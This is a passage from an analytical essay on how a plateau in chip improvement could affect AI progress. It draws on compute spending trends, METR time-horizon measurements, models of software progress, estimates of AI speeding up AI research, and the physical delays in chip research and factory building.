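| Largest training runs | 3.5× | 1.49× | 5.2× | 24% |
| AI chips sold, year to late 2025 | 1.56× | 1.81× | 2.8× | 57% |
| Spending grows with the economy | 1.03× | 1.49× | 1.53× | 93% |
| The same, with no better chips | 1.03× | 1× | 1.03× | none |

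Spending on AI chips can't outgrow the economy forever. At $60 billion a quarter, it is about 0.2 per cent of world output. If it doubled every year, it would reach 5 per cent in about five years, and at 1.56-fold a year it would take about eight. Nobody knows when investors would stop raising that share, but once they did, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy, perhaps 3 per cent a year. Nearly all further growth in compute would then have to come from better chips.

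The damage from a plateau therefore depends on when it starts. If chips had stopped improving in 2026 while budgets kept rising, compute for the largest training runs would still have grown about 3.5-fold a year. If chips stop improving after budgets have levelled off, compute will take 23 years to double, compared with about five months recently.

### How task length depends on compute

To convert growth in compute into growth in what AI can do, we need a measure of ability. A common one is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. METR then fits a curve to each agent's chance of success, and the agent's horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. An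 agent with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it usually works several times faster than people do.

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to that trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

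Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is the compute that developers use to train a model. A measures the quality of the software, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling the training compute. The first equation means only that the time horizon depends on the product of A and C.

The second equation describes how software improves. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ measures how much faster progress becomes when they have more of it. β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as software gets better.

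Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of software, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ. Software therefore settles into growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, measured in logarithms. If training and experiments each take a steady share of a company's research compute, the result is

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.

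Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes, trained with nearly the same software but different amounts of compute. If γ is constant, a graph of the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of compute should be a straight line, with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95 per cent after the researchers corrected for some models having too little training data for their size. The estimated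 slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

The test covers only two model families, and for Qwen, Whitfill and colleagues had to infer time horizons from other benchmarks. The line also bends slightly at the top, which suggests that extra compute may bring smaller gains in larger models. The researchers consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

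The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI agents would reach a time horizon of one month at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability, they would reach it seven years late. Distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the bend in the trend line is real, even a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability would arrive seven years late rather than two years late.

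All these delays come from slower spending. The forecast assumes that computation per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025, so it does not describe an end to chip progress. It also excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up software research enough to make compute matter less.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of how a chip plateau would affect progress. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months when compute grows fivefold a year. If chips stop improving but spending on training still rises 3.5-fold a year, the doubling time lengthens to nine months. If chips keep improving but spending grows only with the economy, it becomes about 26 months. If chips stop improving and spending grows only with the economy, it becomes more than 30 years. This last figure describes the long run. Progress would slow more gradually at first, because software would keep improving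 for years from ideas researchers had not yet used up.

### Time horizons have grown faster than the forecast

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 more doublings. At the current pace, models would reach that length in the second half of 2027, well before either date in the forecast.

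This does not refute the predicted delay, because the spending slowdown that would cause it has not begun. But it is a problem for the idea that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. The doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, so the time horizon's growth rate nearly doubled, and there is no sign that the growth rate of training compute did the same. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as one can for most of METR's tasks.

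AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data from Anthropic, Claude's developer. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic saying the report "is missing too much".

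Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up 1.46-fold, or twofold if the company also doubles its research compute. Once Tadepalli counts the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. On this view, a company that could no longer expand its compute would lose much of the benefit of AI researchers.

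Surveys at OpenAI also suggest that compute is still very valuable to researchers. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer for staff was 40 per cent. By the formula above, losing that much compute or labour would slow progress by 15 or 24 per cent, respectively. The answers therefore imply that the agents speed up progress roughly 1.2- to 1.3-fold, much less than the doubling at Anthropic. These are quick answers to a hypothetical question at a different company, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect.

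Time horizons on real work are shorter too. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which puts their 50 per cent horizon at roughly three hours. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. But the same data show rapid improvement. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. Their horizon therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least at that level of reliability.

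METR's estimate of the growth rate is also more reliable than its estimates of exact time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task changed doubling times by less than 10 per cent. A consistent error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### What a forecast from 2023 missed

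In a 2023 Asterisk essay on what the end of Moore's law would do to AI, Sarah Constantin described several possible futures. In a moderately likely one, stacked transistors keep Moore's law going until 2040, and the speed of a leading chip rises about 100,000-fold from 2022. In a more pessimistic one, speed rises about 100-fold by 2030 and then stops improving.

In the most pessimistic scenario, memory bandwidth limited growth. With the best chips busy 60 per cent of the time, a six-month training run would spend about two and a half months moving data to and from memory. Memory bandwidth had risen only 30-fold in 20 years, or about 19 per cent a year. If companies accepted at most a doubling of the waiting time, Constantin calculated, compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which the essay says would look like "getting GPT-5 in 2040".

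OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A model's name doesn't reveal its size, so training compute is a better comparison. Outside estimates usually put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 25 times as much. Developers therefore passed the scenario's limit for 2040 about 15 years early.

The main mistake was to apply the growth in one chip's memory bandwidth to a whole training run. Each AI chip has its own memory, so a company that buys ten times as many chips gets ten times the total bandwidth. Processing many pieces of text at once also reduces how often chips have to read from memory, just as serving many users at once does. Data still has to travel between chips, which limits how many can work together efficiently, but this limit turned out to be much looser than the scenario assumed.

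Constantin also underestimated how much companies would spend. Constantin correctly said that sustaining the growth in compute would take many more chips and far more money, but doubted that the trend would last. Training costs kept rising about 3.5-fold a year. High-bandwidth memory also improved faster than the ordinary memory used in the calculation.

The essay listed better memory and more efficient software as reasons the memory limit might not hold, and said that AI progress could even accelerate without scaling. In September 2024, developers began introducing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models have since gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, compared with 6 for other models. Larger budgets contributed to that gain, but so did a change in how developers use compute.

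### How far software could go on the same chips

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell much faster than that average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

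Better chips explain little of the 13-fold annual fall in cost. If chip price-performance rises 1.49-fold a year, it accounts for about 16 per cent of that fall, measured in logarithms. Without this improvement, costs would still fall almost ninefold a year. Lower profit margins may account for some of the rest, but most of it probably comes from software.

However, this measures how cheaply developers can repeat something AI can already do. They often make a cheap model by training it on the answers of a larger one, which somebody has to pay for first. For training, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better software has had the same effect as multiplying compute by 3.5 each year, but this rate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 37.

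Software gains may also depend on growing compute, partly because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They report that the main innovations, tested on small models, and others from the literature together explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the remainder came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the previous design grows with compute. If compute had stayed at its 2012 level, the transformer would have improved efficiency far less.

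The other reason is that researchers need compute for experiments. In the second equation of Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress would continue if that compute stopped growing, but it would slow because nothing would offset ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, for example, and software is improving 3.5-fold a year when compute stops growing, it would from then on improve by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. The first doubling would take about ten months, but the fourth would take more than six years. After ten years software would be about 13 times as good, compared with more than 200,000 times at the old rate.

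AI researchers could soften this slowdown. Suppose AI does the research, and software that is twice as good provides twice as much research labour on the same chips. Progress then feeds on itself. Whether it speeds up depends on α, the share of research input that comes from labour rather than experimental compute. The growth rate of software becomes proportional to

A^(αλ − β).

Progress accelerates only if αλ is greater than β. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI of about 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, which multiply to 0.64. With those values, progress still slows, but much less. In the example above, software would be about 110 times as good after ten years, rather than 13 times as good.

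These estimates come from a single company, and a moderate error could reverse the result. If experiments needed little compute and λ/β were slightly above 1, software could improve faster and faster on the same chips. The formula also assumes that better software only increases the number of AI researchers a company has, although it might also make them more talented. So far AI does best where results are easy to check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

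### Whether AI could shorten a chip plateau

AI could also help engineers find silicon's successor. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: writing better AI software, developing better chip technology, and building more chips by automating factories and their suppliers. New software can be used almost immediately, while new chip technology has to be manufactured first and new factories take longer still. But if software alone could not keep progress accelerating, better chips might do so by giving AI more compute to design the next chips.

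History offers some support for this. Bloom and colleagues estimated an 18-fold rise in semiconductor researchers, or about four doublings. Transistor density doubled about 21 times over the same period, so each doubling of research effort went with roughly five doublings of density. If AI could do the research, and its labour grew in proportion to the quality of its chips, any ratio above one would make progress accelerate.

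That ratio of five comes from decades when engineers could still shrink every part of a transistor. If density doubles only every seven years, as in imec's roadmap, and research effort keeps growing at its old rate, each doubling of effort will produce roughly one and a half doublings of density. The ratio will fall further as chips approach physical limits, so we can't infer much from the past ratio about how much AI could do near the end of scaling.

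One reply to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill is that chip research requires making and testing devices as well as thinking. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in a factory, and a standard reliability test runs for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Suppose a new transistor needs 15 more years of work, with 40 per cent of that time spent on design and analysis and the rest on making and testing devices. If AI made design and analysis ten times faster, the total would fall to 9.6 years, and if AI made them instant, it would still be nine years.

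AI could reduce the rest by choosing better experiments or replacing some of them with simulations. How much this would help depends on the problem. Immersion lithography needed little new science, yet ASML first worked on it more than a decade after IBM described it. An AI system that searched for neglected old ideas might have saved much of that time. It could have done less for EUV's light source, which engineers could improve only by building and running machines. The remaining problems with 2D transistors are more like those of the light source. Chip design is easier to speed up because software can check a circuit in minutes or hours, but designing better circuits does not produce a replacement for silicon.

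Building factories adds a further delay. Epoch AI estimates that even a gigawatt-scale data centre, which uses existing chips, takes about two years to build. A leading chip factory usually takes longer, and its suppliers may first have to develop new machines for it. Robots might shorten this, but building them would also take time.

AI can't remove the physical limits either, and it could make chipmakers reach them sooner. In the formula for the gap, S + L − E, faster research shortens the development time, L, but may also bring forward the end of shrinking, E. If AI had doubled the speed of all chip research from 2026, imec's date for gate spacing to level off would have moved from 2031 to about 2028, and its date for 2D transistors from 2041 to about 2033, halving the gap from ten years to five. The gap could grow if AI sped up work on silicon much more than work on new materials. The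 energy ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated would stay the same unless AI found a way around its assumptions.

AI would help most if it became good at this kind of research while compute was still growing quickly. imec's date of 2031 leaves about five years, and spending on AI chips could keep rising for roughly that long before reaching 5 per cent of world output. At METR's current pace, time horizons on software tasks would double more than 16 times in that time, but an agent that can finish very long software tasks may still have to wait three months for a wafer.
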